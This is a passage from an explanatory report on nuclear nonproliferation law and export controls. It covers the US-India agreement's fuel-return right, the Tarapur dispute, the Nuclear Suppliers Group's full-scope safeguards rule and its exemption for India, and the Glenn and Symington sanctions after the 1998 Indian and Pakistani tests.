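The timing rule is more restrictive. A supplier has to demand return before the agreement ends, and Article 14 is not among the provisions that continue afterwards. According to the Carnegie chart, no other Section 123 agreement limited the right in this way. Consultation and compensation are less unusual, since Japan's agreement with the United States also provides for them (Varadarajan 2007).

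Step 6 probably gives India its strongest protection. The two governments have to agree on the amount, and the agreement provides only for negotiation if they cannot. It does not specify whether the costs of removal include replacing the lost electricity. The value of spent fuel is also debatable. In 1980, Rowen thought Tarapur's plutonium should have a negative price, because extracting it cost more than the uranium it would replace, but he expected India to ask for a high price.

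The agreement's fuel assurances are in tension with the return right. Article 5.6 commits the United States to support an Indian fuel reserve large enough to guard against disruption for the lifetime of India's reactors. If supply is disrupted anyway, the two governments are to convene friendly suppliers, such as Russia, France and the United Kingdom, to restore it. Under Article 14, the return right is not meant to weaken these assurances. The United States might therefore ask India to return American fuel while India was asking it for help finding more.

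Burns rejected that reading. He told an American interviewer that it was "absolutely false" that the United States would help India find other fuel after a test, according to Rediff. But Article 5.6 contains no exception for a test, so India could reasonably argue that any stoppage is a disruption. The American claim would also generally not cover fuel that India had already bought elsewhere for its reserve.

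India may also take "corrective measures" if foreign fuel stops. The agreement does not define these measures, and India's right to take them outlasts the agreement. The agreement puts India's civilian plants under safeguards permanently, but it ties this promise to the fuel assurances. Goldschmidt warned that the draft safeguards agreement would let India judge for itself whether its access to fuel was good enough, and withdraw if it was not. If he was right, a supply cut-off could end the inspections that the United States would most want to keep. The fallback clause would not help much, because it says only that the two governments "should consult and agree on appropriate verification measures" if the IAEA can no longer apply safeguards, and India could withhold its agreement.

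### Tarapur

The United States had already argued about this with India over Tarapur, where General Electric supplied two reactors with a combined output of about 380 megawatts. Under the 1963 agreement, the United States would sell India all the enriched uranium the station needed for 30 years, and India would run the station only on that uranium and plutonium produced from it. India could reprocess the spent fuel at home only if both governments determined that safeguards would work there.

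The United States could also end the agreement and require India to return the equipment and the safeguarded nuclear material if India broke its promises and did not put things right within a reasonable time. Testing a bomb did not in itself give the United States this right. The plutonium for India's 1974 test came from the CIRUS reactor, so India could test without breaking the Tarapur agreement.

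In 1978 Congress made full-scope safeguards a condition of nuclear exports, with a grace period that ended in March 1980. India refused to accept them. By then Tarapur's spent fuel contained more than 1,000 kilograms of plutonium, and India argued that if the United States stopped supplying fuel, India would no longer be bound by its own obligations under their agreement. The United States disagreed. India had prepared for this argument in 1963 by having the agreement state that it accepted controls on the reactors because they would run only on American fuel.

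The State Department took the threat seriously. It warned the Senate in a fact sheet that after a cut-off India might reprocess the spent fuel, remove Tarapur from IAEA safeguards (which no country had yet done with any facility), and end the American veto over other uses of the material. Rowen called this blackmail and described the plutonium as a "hostage". He suggested that Congress allow more fuel only if India returned the spent fuel, and that the United States offer to write off some of India's debt in exchange. The United States had lent India $72 million at 0.75 per cent interest to build the station, and India had repaid only $11 million. The next day the administration announced that President Carter had approved two more fuel shipments, without requiring India to return the spent fuel.

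The Reagan administration decided to stop supplying India with fuel. In April 1981, one of its officials told Indian negotiators that Washington would still control the spent fuel, according to a press report in Papers Past. India replied that a 1978 American law could not change a 1963 agreement. But a minister told the Rajya Sabha (1982), the upper house of India's parliament, that India did not want to break the agreement itself because parts of it were to India's advantage.

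The United States eventually got France to take over the supply. The United States and India waived their rights and duties to trade fuel with each other but left the controls unchanged. The first French shipment arrived in May 1983, and China and Russia later sold India fuel for the station. The cut-off was a weak penalty for refusing full-scope safeguards because the United States both imposed it and arranged the replacement supply. It arranged the replacement largely to protect its claim on material it had already delivered.

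That claim was due to be tested again in 1993, when the 30-year agreement expired. India contended that all American rights would end with the agreement, so it could use the plutonium in weapons. Milhollin estimated that there would be about 1,800 kilograms of it by then, enough for 225 bombs. He argued that the time limit applied only to the fuel sales. Otherwise, the United States would have agreed in 1963 to supply what amounted to a military reactor, as long as India waited for the agreement to expire. Plutonium from fuel shipped in the last few years would also never have been under any controls.

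This is a convincing account of what American officials must have wanted, but the documents support his case less well. The 1963 agreement as a whole "shall remain in force for a period of thirty (30) years", and it has no clause preserving any duty after that. The IAEA's safeguards agreement was to last only as long as the 1963 agreement. Rowen, who was unsympathetic to India's position, told the Senate that the United States would have "no residual rights" after 1993. In its 1978 Act, Congress removed the doubt for new agreements by requiring safeguards that outlast them.

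Whatever its legal rights, the United States was losing leverage over India. The Wisconsin Project's *Tarapur* (1984) urged it to act while France was still delivering fuel, because after 1993 there would be no deliveries left to suspend. The paper proposed stopping the fuel until India gave assurances and, if India refused, calling in American aid loans. Kanavi (1993) reported that an Indian delegation came home from Washington without a settlement on 7 October 1993, shortly before the agreement was due to expire.

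The spent fuel stayed in India. The following February, Down To Earth's *US lifts embargo* (1994) reported that the United States had conceded India's right to reprocess it, and that India would sign a new agreement with the IAEA in March. The report of a concession was probably too optimistic. It seems to have been based on the IAEA's approval of an Indian plan to use fuel containing plutonium. About 40 years after the original agreement, an official of India's Department of Atomic Energy complained that a large volume of Tarapur's spent fuel had piled up, and that India could neither reprocess it nor send it back to the United States (India Environment Portal, *India should have right to reprocess spent fuel*).

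In 2010 the United States and India agreed on terms for reprocessing American-supplied fuel at two new Indian plants under IAEA safeguards. India had built neither plant by June 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Cooperation with India*. The terms allow the United States to suspend its consent to reprocessing, and if the suspension lasts more than six months, the governments must consult about compensation. Chellaney (2010), in *Full official text and key features of U.S.-India reprocessing agreement*, objected that this does not oblige the United States to pay anything. Suspending consent is therefore much cheaper for Washington than taking the fuel back under Article 14, which would also require casks and a storage site in the United States.

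## Do other suppliers cut off a state without full-scope safeguards?

Mostly they do, at least for new reactors and fuel. Since 1992 the main nuclear exporters have followed a common rule that a non-nuclear-weapon state must have full-scope safeguards before it can buy. A state that left the NPT and let its inspections lapse would therefore risk losing supply from other countries as well as the United States. But the rule is voluntary, and Russia and China have used its exceptions to supply India and Pakistan. In 2008 the exporters also exempted India from the rule.

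### Why one supplier's cut-off fails

If the United States stops selling reactor fuel to a country but another exporter will sell it the same fuel, the buyer loses only some time and perhaps some money. The delay can be long, because fuel is made for a particular reactor design, but France did replace American fuel at Tarapur. A cut-off also gives other exporters a commercial reason to replace the lost supply, since they gain a customer. A government that expects this has less reason to stop supply.

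Britain met the same problem over Pakistan in the 1970s. Inverters control the frequency of an electric current and are ordinary industrial parts, but some high-frequency types can drive the centrifuges that enrich uranium. Stewart (2025), in *Finally a functional regime*, used British archives to show that the British government knew as early as 1976 that Pakistan might be trying to buy them. Pakistan had working centrifuges by 1978. In October 1978, a British trade official who doubted that export controls would work accepted them as the only practical way to stop one sale. Britain then had to ask five other countries that made inverters, and six more that might make them, to control their exports too. Some agreed, but slowly and on varying terms.

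### From India's test to a common rule

A group that could have coordinated those controls already existed, but it had stopped meeting. Supplier states had formed it in response to India's first nuclear test, on 18 May 1974, which India called a peaceful explosion. The CIRUS reactor, which made the plutonium for the test, was not under safeguards, partly because Canada had agreed to supply it before the IAEA existed. The test did not break the NPT because India had not joined the treaty.

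Exporters already had a forum, the Zangger Committee, which had met since 1971 to interpret the NPT's rule on exports. It drew up a "trigger list" of items that members should export only under safeguards. But according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), the committee asks buyers outside the treaty for safeguards only on the supplied items and the material that passes through them. France, an important exporter, was also outside the NPT at the time and would not work through a body tied to it.

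The idea of a new group came out of a discussion between Henry Kissinger, the US secretary of state, and his planning staff ten weeks after the test. The United States invited Britain, Canada, France, Japan, the Soviet Union and West Germany. The seven countries began meeting in London in 1975 and became known as the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG).

The seven governments soon agreed to require promises of peaceful use and physical protection, and to show restraint in selling enrichment and reprocessing plants, but they could not agree on full-scope safeguards. In September 1975 Britain counted four governments in favour and two more that would go along if France did. France refused. It considered linking exports to the NPT discriminatory, and its officials wanted common rules mainly to stop suppliers from competing for sales by setting looser conditions.

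Britain considered getting round this with a scheme it called "contamination", in which any plant that handled safeguarded material would also come under safeguards. Inspections would then gradually spread through a buyer's nuclear programme. American officials doubted the scheme would work. They hoped France would dislike it almost as much as full-scope safeguards and would settle for requiring full-scope safeguards only from buyers of sensitive plants. In November 1975 France instead accepted guidelines with no full-scope condition, and the IAEA published them in 1978.

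By then the group had stopped meeting, and it did not meet between September 1977 and March 1991. The Carter administration cared most about reprocessing and had started an international study of the nuclear fuel cycle, which gave governments a reason to wait. France also opposed further meetings because developing countries already suspected the suppliers of colluding against them. Stewart found that several governments, including Britain, West Germany and the Soviet Union, wanted to continue.

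Stewart attributes its return mainly to the discovery of a secret nuclear programme in Iraq, a member of the NPT. France had also changed its position and by March 1991 was ready to accept full-scope safeguards as a condition of supply. It joined the NPT in August 1992. The NSG adopted the condition in Warsaw in April 1992 for all significant new exports to non-nuclear-weapon states. Several members, including the United States and Germany, already had a similar rule, but British officials noted that the terms varied and that implementation had been patchy.

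Suppliers adopted the common rule 18 years after India's test. The United States and Britain had failed to persuade France in the 1970s. The main reasons France later changed its mind included the end of the Cold War and its own disarmament diplomacy.

### What the rule requires

The Nuclear Suppliers Group's current *Guidelines for Nuclear Transfers* (2023), which the IAEA circulates as INFCIRC/254, Part 1, cover nuclear material, reactors, fuel-cycle plants, specialised equipment and the related technology. A supplier should export these to a non-nuclear-weapon state only when that state has an IAEA safeguards agreement in force covering all nuclear material in its current and future peaceful activities. The general rule does not mention the NPT.

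The guidelines make an exception for exports that are "essential for the safe operation of existing facilities", if those facilities are under safeguards. The supplier should inform the other members and consult them if appropriate, but it does not need their approval. The rule does not cover agreements and contracts made by 3 April 1992. For a supplier that joined the group later, it covers only agreements made after joining. Suppliers promise to work towards full-scope safeguards under their older agreements, but set no deadline.

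| What the state wants to buy | What the guidelines ask for | Could a state outside the NPT qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| New reactors, fuel and equipment | Full-scope safeguards in force | Yes, by signing a new agreement with the IAEA |
| Items essential to the safety of an existing plant | Safeguards on that plant | Yes, in exceptional cases |
| Supplies under an exempt older agreement | Safeguards on the supplied items | Yes |
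| Enrichment or reprocessing plants and technology | NPT membership, full compliance and several other conditions | No |

A state that left the NPT would stop meeting the general condition when its full-scope agreement expired. Under the guidelines, suppliers should also get every buyer to promise beforehand that, if its full-scope agreement ends, it will bring into force a new IAEA agreement on the items it has received. This promise is weaker than the dormant agreement Goldschmidt proposed, because the state would still have to sign the new agreement after leaving the NPT.

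If the IAEA decides that it can no longer apply safeguards at all, the supplier and the buyer should work out their own inspections. If the buyer rejects these, it should let the supplier take the items back. Other suppliers therefore have a return right too, though it applies under different conditions from the American one, and the spent fuel would be just as hard to move.

The guidelines have a separate procedure for misconduct. If a supplier believes that a buyer has broken its undertakings, for example through a nuclear explosion or the "illegal termination or violation of IAEA safeguards", the suppliers should consult promptly. Each should consider suspending exports in the meantime, and none should act in a way that undercuts the others. They should then agree on a response, which could include ending all nuclear transfers.

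If the IAEA's board finds a state in non-compliance, or decides that the agency cannot verify that no material has been diverted, the group holds a special meeting within a month. The suppliers "support" suspending exports in such cases but leave the decision to national governments or the Security Council. Exports under the safety exception can continue even then.

A state that had left the NPT lawfully could argue that the misconduct procedure did not apply, because it had not terminated its safeguards illegally. It would probably be right, but it would gain little, because it would no longer meet the general condition however its safeguards had ended. Section 128 likewise stops American exports without any finding of misconduct.

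To qualify again for reactors and fuel, the state would have to bring a new full-scope agreement into force with the IAEA, but it would not have to rejoin the NPT. In 1995, however, the treaty's members decided that new supply should also depend on a legally binding commitment not to acquire nuclear weapons, which a regional treaty banning such weapons could provide. Each supplier should also satisfy itself that its exports would not contribute to proliferation, and a state that had just left the NPT might find it hard to convince suppliers of that.

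The rule for enrichment and reprocessing exports is stricter. Until 2011 suppliers had promised only to exercise restraint. The IAEA (2011) then published new criteria, under which the buyer must be a party to the NPT "in full compliance with its obligations". It must also have no serious safeguards breach under consideration by the IAEA's board, and promise the supplier effective safeguards in perpetuity. A state that leaves the NPT is therefore disqualified, even if it keeps full-scope safeguards. But the rule would not close a plant the state already had, and a state with a working enrichment plant has less need to import another.

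Governments may add their own conditions. Australia, a large uranium exporter, requires non-nuclear-weapon states to belong to the NPT before it sells them uranium, but it made an exception for India in an agreement that took effect in 2015.

### Russian sales to India

Russia was the first member to test the new rule. According to Stewart, Russia's plans to supply India with enriched uranium and a nuclear power plant were already causing concern in 1994.

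Russia justified the power plant, at Kudankulam in southern India, by citing a 1988 agreement between India and the Soviet Union. This was a reasonable defence because the guidelines exempt agreements made before April 1992, although construction didn't start until 2002.

Russia also sold India fuel for Tarapur, and NTI's *Nuclear Suppliers Group* records that Russia cited safety as the reason. The safety argument is weaker for fuel than for parts or expert help. An old reactor may need imported parts or expert help to stay safe, but a reactor without fresh fuel can be shut down. Most members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group objected to a shipment in 2001. Russia went ahead anyway, and sold India more fuel on the same grounds in 2006.

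These sales suggest how a state that left the NPT might keep a reactor running. It would need a supplier willing to call the fuel a safety measure, and inspections would have to continue at the reactor itself.

### The exemption for India

In July 2005 President Bush promised India full civil nuclear cooperation. American law and the NSG's guidelines both stood in the way, because India had nuclear weapons and uninspected plants.

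The U.S. Congress' *Henry J. Hyde United States-India Peaceful Atomic Energy Cooperation Act of 2006* (2006) allowed the president to waive the full-scope safeguards condition in American law for India, but only after the NSG had agreed by consensus to permit supply. The Act supports nuclear trade with a state that has never joined the NPT if it is a democracy, has handled its nuclear technology responsibly and has a foreign policy "congruent" with that of the United States. Trade should also induce such a state to tighten its export controls and hold back its weapons programme. The Act forbids any American transfer to India that is inconsistent with the group's guidelines at the time, which makes the guidelines binding in US law in this one case.

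The Act also makes it American policy to try to stop other suppliers from stepping in when the United States ends nuclear exports to a country. It calls for NSG members to suspend trade with a violator until they have agreed on a joint response. This policy is hard to reconcile with the fuel assurances the United States gave India a year later, or with what it did at Tarapur.

The United States then asked the NSG for an exemption. Members discussed a draft in August 2008 without reaching agreement. According to Scoop's *US-India civil nuclear agreement* (2008), New Zealand's disarmament minister, Phil Goff, described the talks as "robust and constructive" and expected a revised text. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's *NSG Public Statement* (2008) records that members adopted one by consensus on 6 September. WILPF, an international women's peace organisation, complained that the United States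 had put "strong-arm pressure" on six governments that had openly opposed the deal.

*Text of the India-related waiver by the Nuclear Suppliers’ Group (NSG)* (2008) bases the exemption on India's commitments. India was separating its civilian plants from its military ones and placing the civilian ones under safeguards. It would sign an Additional Protocol for the civilian plants, follow the NSG's export rules, keep enrichment and reprocessing technology from states that lacked it, and continue its moratorium on nuclear tests. In return, NSG members could sell to India's safeguarded civilian plants, and would tell each other about approved sales. India's foreign minister, Pranab Mukherjee, called the result a "clean waiver". In *Statement by Minister of External Affairs Mr. Pranab Mukherjee* (2008), he argued that it would help India meet its energy needs and help the world deal with climate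 change.

Some of these undertakings were worth having, particularly the safeguards on more of India's reactors. But India gave up none of its weapons, and its military plants stayed closed to inspectors. Imported uranium could also free India's own uranium for bombs. Congress seems to have recognised this risk, since in the Hyde Act it told the US government to encourage India not to make more weapons material in its uninspected plants.

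WILPF went further and said that the exemption violated the NPT. This is doubtful, because safeguards on the exported items alone can satisfy the treaty's export rule, which is how the Zangger Committee has always applied it. A better objection is that the NPT's members decided in 1995 that any new supply should require full-scope safeguards and a binding promise not to acquire nuclear weapons, and India had met neither condition.

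The exemption is also vague about what would end it. Rediff's *No direct reference to nuclear tests in NSG waiver document* (2008) pointed out that the exemption does not directly mention future Indian tests. If even one member thinks circumstances require a meeting, the group must meet and follow its usual procedure for violations. Members could then agree to stop all supply. If one refused, the others could still stop their own exports, but India would keep that supplier.

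The exemption that the United States had pressed for made a future American cut-off easier for India to withstand, because India could now buy from other suppliers. France signed a nuclear agreement with India on 30 September 2008, ten days before the United States signed its own, and Russia followed in December. The French company AREVA supplied 300 tonnes of uranium. American companies, however, had not begun nuclear trade with India by June 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service, and were wary of an Indian law that made reactor suppliers liable for accidents.

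The exemption left sales of enrichment and reprocessing technology restricted under the group's separate rules. In 2011 the group added a requirement that buyers belong to the NPT, which disqualified India.

### China's reactors at Chashma

Pakistan has no exemption, but China has kept building reactors there. China contracted for the first one at Chashma in 1991 and agreed to build a second shortly before joining the NSG in 2004. The guidelines allow both, since a new member may carry out agreements it made before joining.

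China later built two more reactors at Chashma, which started up in 2016 and 2017. It said that an earlier agreement with Pakistan covered them, and that the cooperation was peaceful, under IAEA safeguards and consistent with its international obligations. The United States replied that the new reactors went beyond the cooperation China had disclosed when it joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and that they needed an exemption like India's.

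China's argument has some support in the text. For a late joiner, the guidelines apply the full-scope condition only to "agreements" made after joining, and do not specify whether each new reactor counts as one. But if a general promise of cooperation from before 2004 is enough, China can keep selling Pakistan reactors indefinitely, and the suppliers' undertaking to bring older agreements under the full-scope condition becomes almost meaningless. The American reading is therefore more convincing, but the NSG has no body that can settle the question. China has since built two larger reactors near Karachi, and in December 2024 it began building a fifth reactor at Chashma.

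### A voluntary group that needs consensus

The NSG's own account of its work, the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026), describes guidelines that are not legally binding and that each government applies through its national law. The group has no permanent secretariat, takes no collective decisions on export licences, and has no mechanism for limiting supply. If a member reads an exception too generously, the others can complain or retaliate, but they cannot overrule it.

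Any change to the guidelines needs the consent of all 48 members. This makes the rule hard to weaken formally, and the United States therefore had to win over every sceptic before India could be exempted. It also makes loopholes hard to close, because a government using one can block the change. New members also need unanimous approval. China has led the opposition to India's membership since 2016, and in 2019 it said that India must first sign the NPT, according to NTI.

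Many developing countries object to the whole arrangement, arguing that exporters are restricting the access to peaceful technology that Article IV promised them. China, although a member of the NSG, has taken up this complaint at the United Nations. *Non-Proliferation, Nuclear Technology and Peaceful Uses* (Maletta, Bromley and Brockmann, 2025) reports that the General Assembly adopted Chinese resolutions on the subject in 2021, 2022 and 2024, with increasing support.

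The rule still matters to the states it excludes. The NSG reports that almost all the export licences its members have refused were for states with uninspected nuclear programmes. India spent three years negotiating its exemption and accepted more inspections to get it, which it would hardly have done if it could already buy what it wanted. Pakistan can buy power reactors, but in practice only from China. Most exporters would probably also refuse new sales to a state that left the NPT without full-scope safeguards, leaving its supply dependent on whether Russia or China was willing to stretch the rules.

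## What do the Glenn and Symington amendments punish, and did the penalties last?

The Symington amendment, which Congress adopted in 1976, punishes trade in enrichment technology outside safeguards. The Glenn amendment of 1977 punishes trade in reprocessing technology and, for non-nuclear-weapon states, a nuclear test. Leaving the NPT does not trigger either law, so a state could leave, let its inspections lapse and build an enrichment plant entirely by itself without facing either law's penalties. The Glenn penalties for a test apply even if the state has never left the treaty.

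The Glenn amendment uses the NPT's definition of a non-nuclear-weapon state, so it covers India and Pakistan and would still cover a state that withdrew from the treaty.

A less familiar provision from 1994 comes closer to punishing withdrawal. The U.S. Code's *Enforcement of nonproliferation treaties* (2019) urges the president to seek UN economic sanctions against any non-nuclear-weapon state that has "terminated, abrogated, or materially violated" its full-scope safeguards agreement. It also bars American aid to such states, though the president can waive the ban after giving Congress 15 days' notice. As with Section 129, it is unclear whether "terminated" covers a lawful exit from the NPT.

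### What triggers each law

In 1994 Congress moved both amendments into the Arms Export Control Act as Sections 101 and 102 and strengthened the penalties for a nuclear test. The current wording is in Title 22 of the U.S. Code, *Foreign Relations and Intercourse*.

| Law | Trigger | Penalty | Waiver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symington (Section 101) | A country delivers or receives enrichment equipment, materials or technology without first meeting two conditions: an agreement on multilateral management, when available, and IAEA safeguards on all the buyer's nuclear fuel and facilities | No economic or military aid, military training grants or military credits | The president certifies that ending aid would seriously harm vital American interests, and that the country has given reliable assurances that it will not develop nuclear weapons |
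| Glenn on reprocessing (Section 102(a)) | A country delivers or receives reprocessing equipment, materials or technology, even under safeguards | The same as Symington | The president certifies that ending aid would seriously harm non-proliferation objectives or otherwise jeopardise the common defence |
| Glenn on tests (Section 102(b)) | A non-nuclear-weapon state explodes or receives a nuclear device, or any country gives it one | Seven penalties, listed below | The president can delay the penalties for up to 30 days of continuous session, but can waive them only if Congress passes a joint resolution |
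| Glenn on bomb designs and components (Section 102(b)) | A country knowingly supplies them to a non-nuclear-weapon state for use in a bomb, or such a state seeks and receives them | The same seven penalties | The president certifies that the penalties would seriously harm vital American interests |

A state must meet the Symington conditions before delivery. If it imported an enrichment plant after meeting them and later left the NPT, its departure would probably not trigger the law, but buying more centrifuge parts after its safeguards had lapsed would.

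### The penalties for a test

When a non-nuclear-weapon state tests a device, the U.S. Code requires the United States to:

1. end foreign aid, except humanitarian aid and food;
2. stop arms sales and cancel export licences for military goods;
3. end military financing;
4. refuse credit, guarantees and other financial help from any government agency;
5. oppose loans to the country by international institutions such as the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund (IMF);
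6. forbid American banks to lend to its government, except for food and farm goods;
7. block exports of specified "dual-use" goods and technology, which have both civilian and military uses.

These penalties extend far beyond nuclear trade. A nuclear test would threaten export finance for a power station or an IMF loan to the government, even if the country had never bought a reactor from the United States. The list does not mention reactors or nuclear fuel, which Section 129 covers.

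### Pakistan, 1979 to 1990

The United States suspended economic and military aid to Pakistan under the Symington amendment in April 1979. According to Grimmett's *Nuclear Sanctions* (2001), a legal report for Congress, American officials had what they considered incontrovertible evidence that Pakistan was secretly trying to build an enrichment plant. The penalty came too late to prevent that effort, since Pakistan had working centrifuges by 1978.

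The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan that December, and the United States came to rely on Pakistan to help oppose the occupation. *Confrontation and Retreat*, Hathaway's study for the Arms Control Association, says Pakistan received aid again from 1982 to 1990 only because presidents waived the Symington amendment. The usual waiver requires reliable assurances that the country will not develop nuclear weapons. For Pakistan, Congress passed a separate law that required the president only to decide that aid was in the national interest.

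Congress was stricter about a nuclear test. The 1981 version of the Glenn amendment did not let President Reagan waive the penalty. Leonard Weiss, a senior aide to Senator John Glenn, later explained that its supporters feared Reagan would overlook a Pakistani test for the sake of the Afghan war (quoted in Morrow and Carriere, 1999, *The Economic Impacts of the 1998 Sanctions on India and Pakistan*). The United States was tolerating Pakistan's enrichment programme while making the penalty for a test harder to avoid.

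In 1985 Congress added the Pressler amendment, which applied only to Pakistan. Each year the president had to certify that Pakistan did not possess a nuclear explosive device and that American aid would significantly reduce the risk of its getting one. Without that certification, most aid and military sales had to stop. According to Hathaway, few people expected a cutoff, and the law was mainly a warning to Pakistan not to take its nuclear program too far.

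President George H. W. Bush signed the last certificate in October 1989 and declined to sign another in October 1990. Soviet troops had left Afghanistan by then, so the United States had much less to lose from the cut-off than a few years earlier. The timing suggests that the war had protected Pakistan from the cut-off, though the evidence that Pakistan had a bomb may also have become harder to deny.

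The cut-off stopped the delivery of 28 F-16 fighter aircraft that Pakistan had bought. Congress exempted most economic aid from the Pressler amendment in 1995. After the 1998 tests, President Clinton agreed to compensate Pakistan for the aircraft with $325 million in cash and $140 million in goods.

### The tests of May 1998

India announced three underground nuclear tests on 11 May 1998 and two more on 13 May. Pakistan announced five on 28 May and a sixth on 30 May. Clinton imposed the Glenn penalties on India on 13 May and on Pakistan on 30 May, the first time any president had used them. He could have delayed them for up to 30 days of continuous session, which would have allowed a waiver to move quickly through the Senate, but chose not to.

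Congress had written the law without much detail, and the administration took until 18 June to announce how it would work. The ban on bank loans was especially awkward because the Indian state was so involved in Indian banks. The US Treasury eventually found an interpretation that exempted American banks, according to Morrow and Carriere.

The direct loss of American aid was small. India had expected $54.3 million in development assistance that year, but Hathaway calculates that two-thirds of it went to exempt activities such as health and child survival. India lost $12 million in direct aid, $9 million in housing loan guarantees, and a few million dollars left over from earlier years. Pakistan had no bilateral aid left to lose because the Pressler amendment had already cut it off.

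The financial sanctions mattered more. The US Export-Import Bank, which helps foreign customers pay for American goods, estimated that the sanctions immediately affected about $500 million of pending exports to India. They might have affected another $3.5 billion if they had lasted. They also delayed several projects, including a $2.5 billion power plant south of Bombay that American companies were building with partial funding from the bank.

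Other governments also imposed penalties. Fourteen countries suspended bilateral aid. Japan's measures were by far the largest and included cancelling $1.2 billion in development loans to India. The United States had less than 18 per cent of the votes in the World Bank and the IMF, so it could not block their loans alone. But the G-8 governments agreed to postpone all loans except those for basic human needs, and Grimmett reports that this held up $1.17 billion for India. However, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Export Administration acknowledged in its *2000 Foreign Policy Report* (2000) that no other country had imposed similar controls on dual-use technology.

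### How the sanctions came off

American wheat farmers won the first exemption. Pakistan was the third-largest foreign buyer of American wheat and relied on US government credit, which the Glenn amendment now prohibited. Pakistan planned to hold a wheat auction in mid-July. The Senate voted 98–0 to exempt farm credits, without the usual committee review, and Clinton signed the law on 14 July. Pakistan's tender for 365,000 tonnes closed the next day, and American farmers won the contract. Hathaway notes that the House of Representatives hardly mentioned non-proliferation in its debate.

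In October 1998 Congress let the president waive most of the financial penalties for a year. Clinton announced the waivers in November, citing Indian and Pakistani commitments on further testing. He restored export finance and military training for both countries, and allowed the United States to support IMF help for Pakistan.

A law of October 1999 removed the time limit and extended the president's authority to the military and export penalties. It also covered the Symington and Pressler amendments. Pakistan thus had a better position under American non-proliferation law 17 months after its tests than at any time since 1990. The Pakistani army had overthrown the elected government on 12 October, the day before the House took up the bill, but this hardly featured in the debate. (A separate law on military coups did stop American aid.)

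On 22 September 2001, eleven days after the attacks on New York and Washington, President George W. Bush waived the remaining nuclear sanctions on both countries, including the bans on military financing and defence exports. Most of the economic penalties had lasted about six months, and the remaining sanctions about 40 months.

Under the 1999 law, the waiver for either country ends if that country explodes another nuclear device or commits certain other violations listed in the Glenn amendment.

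### What the sanctions cost

The best-known estimate of the sanctions' cost is in the U.S. International Trade Commission's *Overview and Analysis of the Economic Impact of U.S. Sanctions* (1999). The commission surveyed 269 companies and trade associations, and used a model of world trade to estimate that reimposing the full sanctions would cost India $320 million, Pakistan $57 million and the United States $161 million. Japan, Europe, Australia and other competitors would gain much of the lost trade. American companies also complained that foreign buyers had begun to see them as unreliable suppliers.

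India's government gave a much higher estimate, about $1.5 billion for 1998. Neither estimate was large for an economy of India's size. Morrow and Carriere equate $4.2 billion with about 1 per cent of Indian GDP, which would make the Indian estimate roughly a third of 1 per cent of GDP and the commission's less than a tenth of 1 per cent.

Morrow and Carriere studied capital flows instead of trade, and found that net inflows to India from April to June 1998 were $4.2 billion lower than a year earlier. They did not blame the sanctions for the whole drop, since the Asian financial crisis, the fear of war and an unpopular Indian budget also worried investors. But share prices responded to news from Washington. Compared with the rest of Asia, the Indian market fell almost 10 per cent just after the United States announced the details of the sanctions in June, and rose about 12 per cent after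 the Senate's vote on wheat.

India could withstand the sanctions. It had $26 billion in foreign reserves, enough to pay for about six months of imports, and it raised more than $4 billion by selling bonds to Indians living abroad. Most of the foreign aid it received came as project loans that lenders paid out over several years, so money from old loans kept arriving after the sanctions stopped new ones.

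Pakistan needed money at once. In April 1998 it had only $1.4 billion in reserves and was waiting for $1.2 billion from an IMF loan agreed the previous year. The tests put that loan in doubt, and confidence collapsed:

- New private investment almost stopped, and by early November reserves had fallen to $458 million.
- The rupee fell from 45 to the dollar in early May to 63 in mid-July on the open market.
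- The Islamic Development Bank was arranging a $1.5 billion rescue, but tied it to Pakistan's relations with the United States and the IMF. By September it could offer only $200 million.
- The government had forecast growth of 6 per cent for the financial year from July 1998, but cut this to 3.1 per cent.

Pakistan's own decisions made the crisis worse. On the day of its first tests, the government froze all foreign-currency accounts to prevent a run on the banks. The freeze stopped the money that Pakistanis abroad had been sending home, a major source of foreign currency.

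The Trade Commission was less convinced that sanctions had hurt Pakistan badly, noting that the economy grew by 5.4 per cent in 1998. That figure probably refers to the financial year that ended in June, only a month after the tests, because Morrow and Carriere give almost the same number for that year. The commission's $57 million estimate is also a poor guide to the crisis, since a trade model is not designed to measure a loss of confidence in a currency. Morrow and Carriere's account of Pakistan is therefore more persuasive, although they cannot separate the effect of the sanctions from that of the frozen accounts.

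The United States could not have caused this much damage alone. Pakistan suffered more than India because it depended on a lender that the United States and its allies could influence together.

### Did automatic penalties deter anyone?

Morrow and Carriere concluded that the United States should keep the sanctions automatic. If a president can choose whether to impose a penalty, a government considering a test may expect him not to, because sanctions also hurt American exporters. They cited the economist Thomas Schelling, who argued that a threat is more credible when the person making it doesn't fully control the final decision. They wanted any waiver to require a new act of Congress.

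Some evidence suggests that outside pressure delayed Indian nuclear tests. Ramaswamy Venkataraman, a former president of India, said the country had finished preparing for a test in 1983, when he was defence minister, but shelved it "because of international pressure". He said the same thing happened in 1995. However, he did not mention the Glenn amendment, and the pressure could have included a lot of ordinary diplomacy.

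Hathaway was more sceptical, because the certainty of sanctions did not stop either country from testing and the sanctions did not make either give up its weapons. He accepted that the two programmes might have moved faster without American opposition. He noted that the United States never used its full economic power, partly because it feared that a bankrupt Pakistan might collapse or sell nuclear technology.

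The automatic rule did lead the president to act. Clinton punished India and Pakistan within two days of their first tests, and his administration's first explanation was that the law required it. But the rule could not bind Congress, which began to undo the penalties in less than two months. An automatic penalty therefore lasts only as long as the legislature supports it, and farmers and exporters had strong reasons to oppose this one. A government considering a test today can also see how quickly the penalties ended last time.

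The threat was weaker still against Pakistan, because the United States had already cut off its aid in 1990 and its rival India had just tested five bombs. The prospect of losing an IMF loan was serious, but to deter a test it would have had to outweigh what Pakistan's leaders saw as a threat to the country's security.

Two failures cannot show how often the threat worked, because a government that was deterred may never reveal that it considered a bomb. The record since 1998 does not settle this either. Only North Korea has tested since then, from 2006 to 2017 (Hall 2026, *30 years later*). Morrow and Carriere had already judged the Glenn amendment irrelevant to North Korea, which was too isolated to lose much. India and Pakistan would lose their waivers if they tested again, but both had shown by 1998 that they could build a working device, so they had less reason to test.

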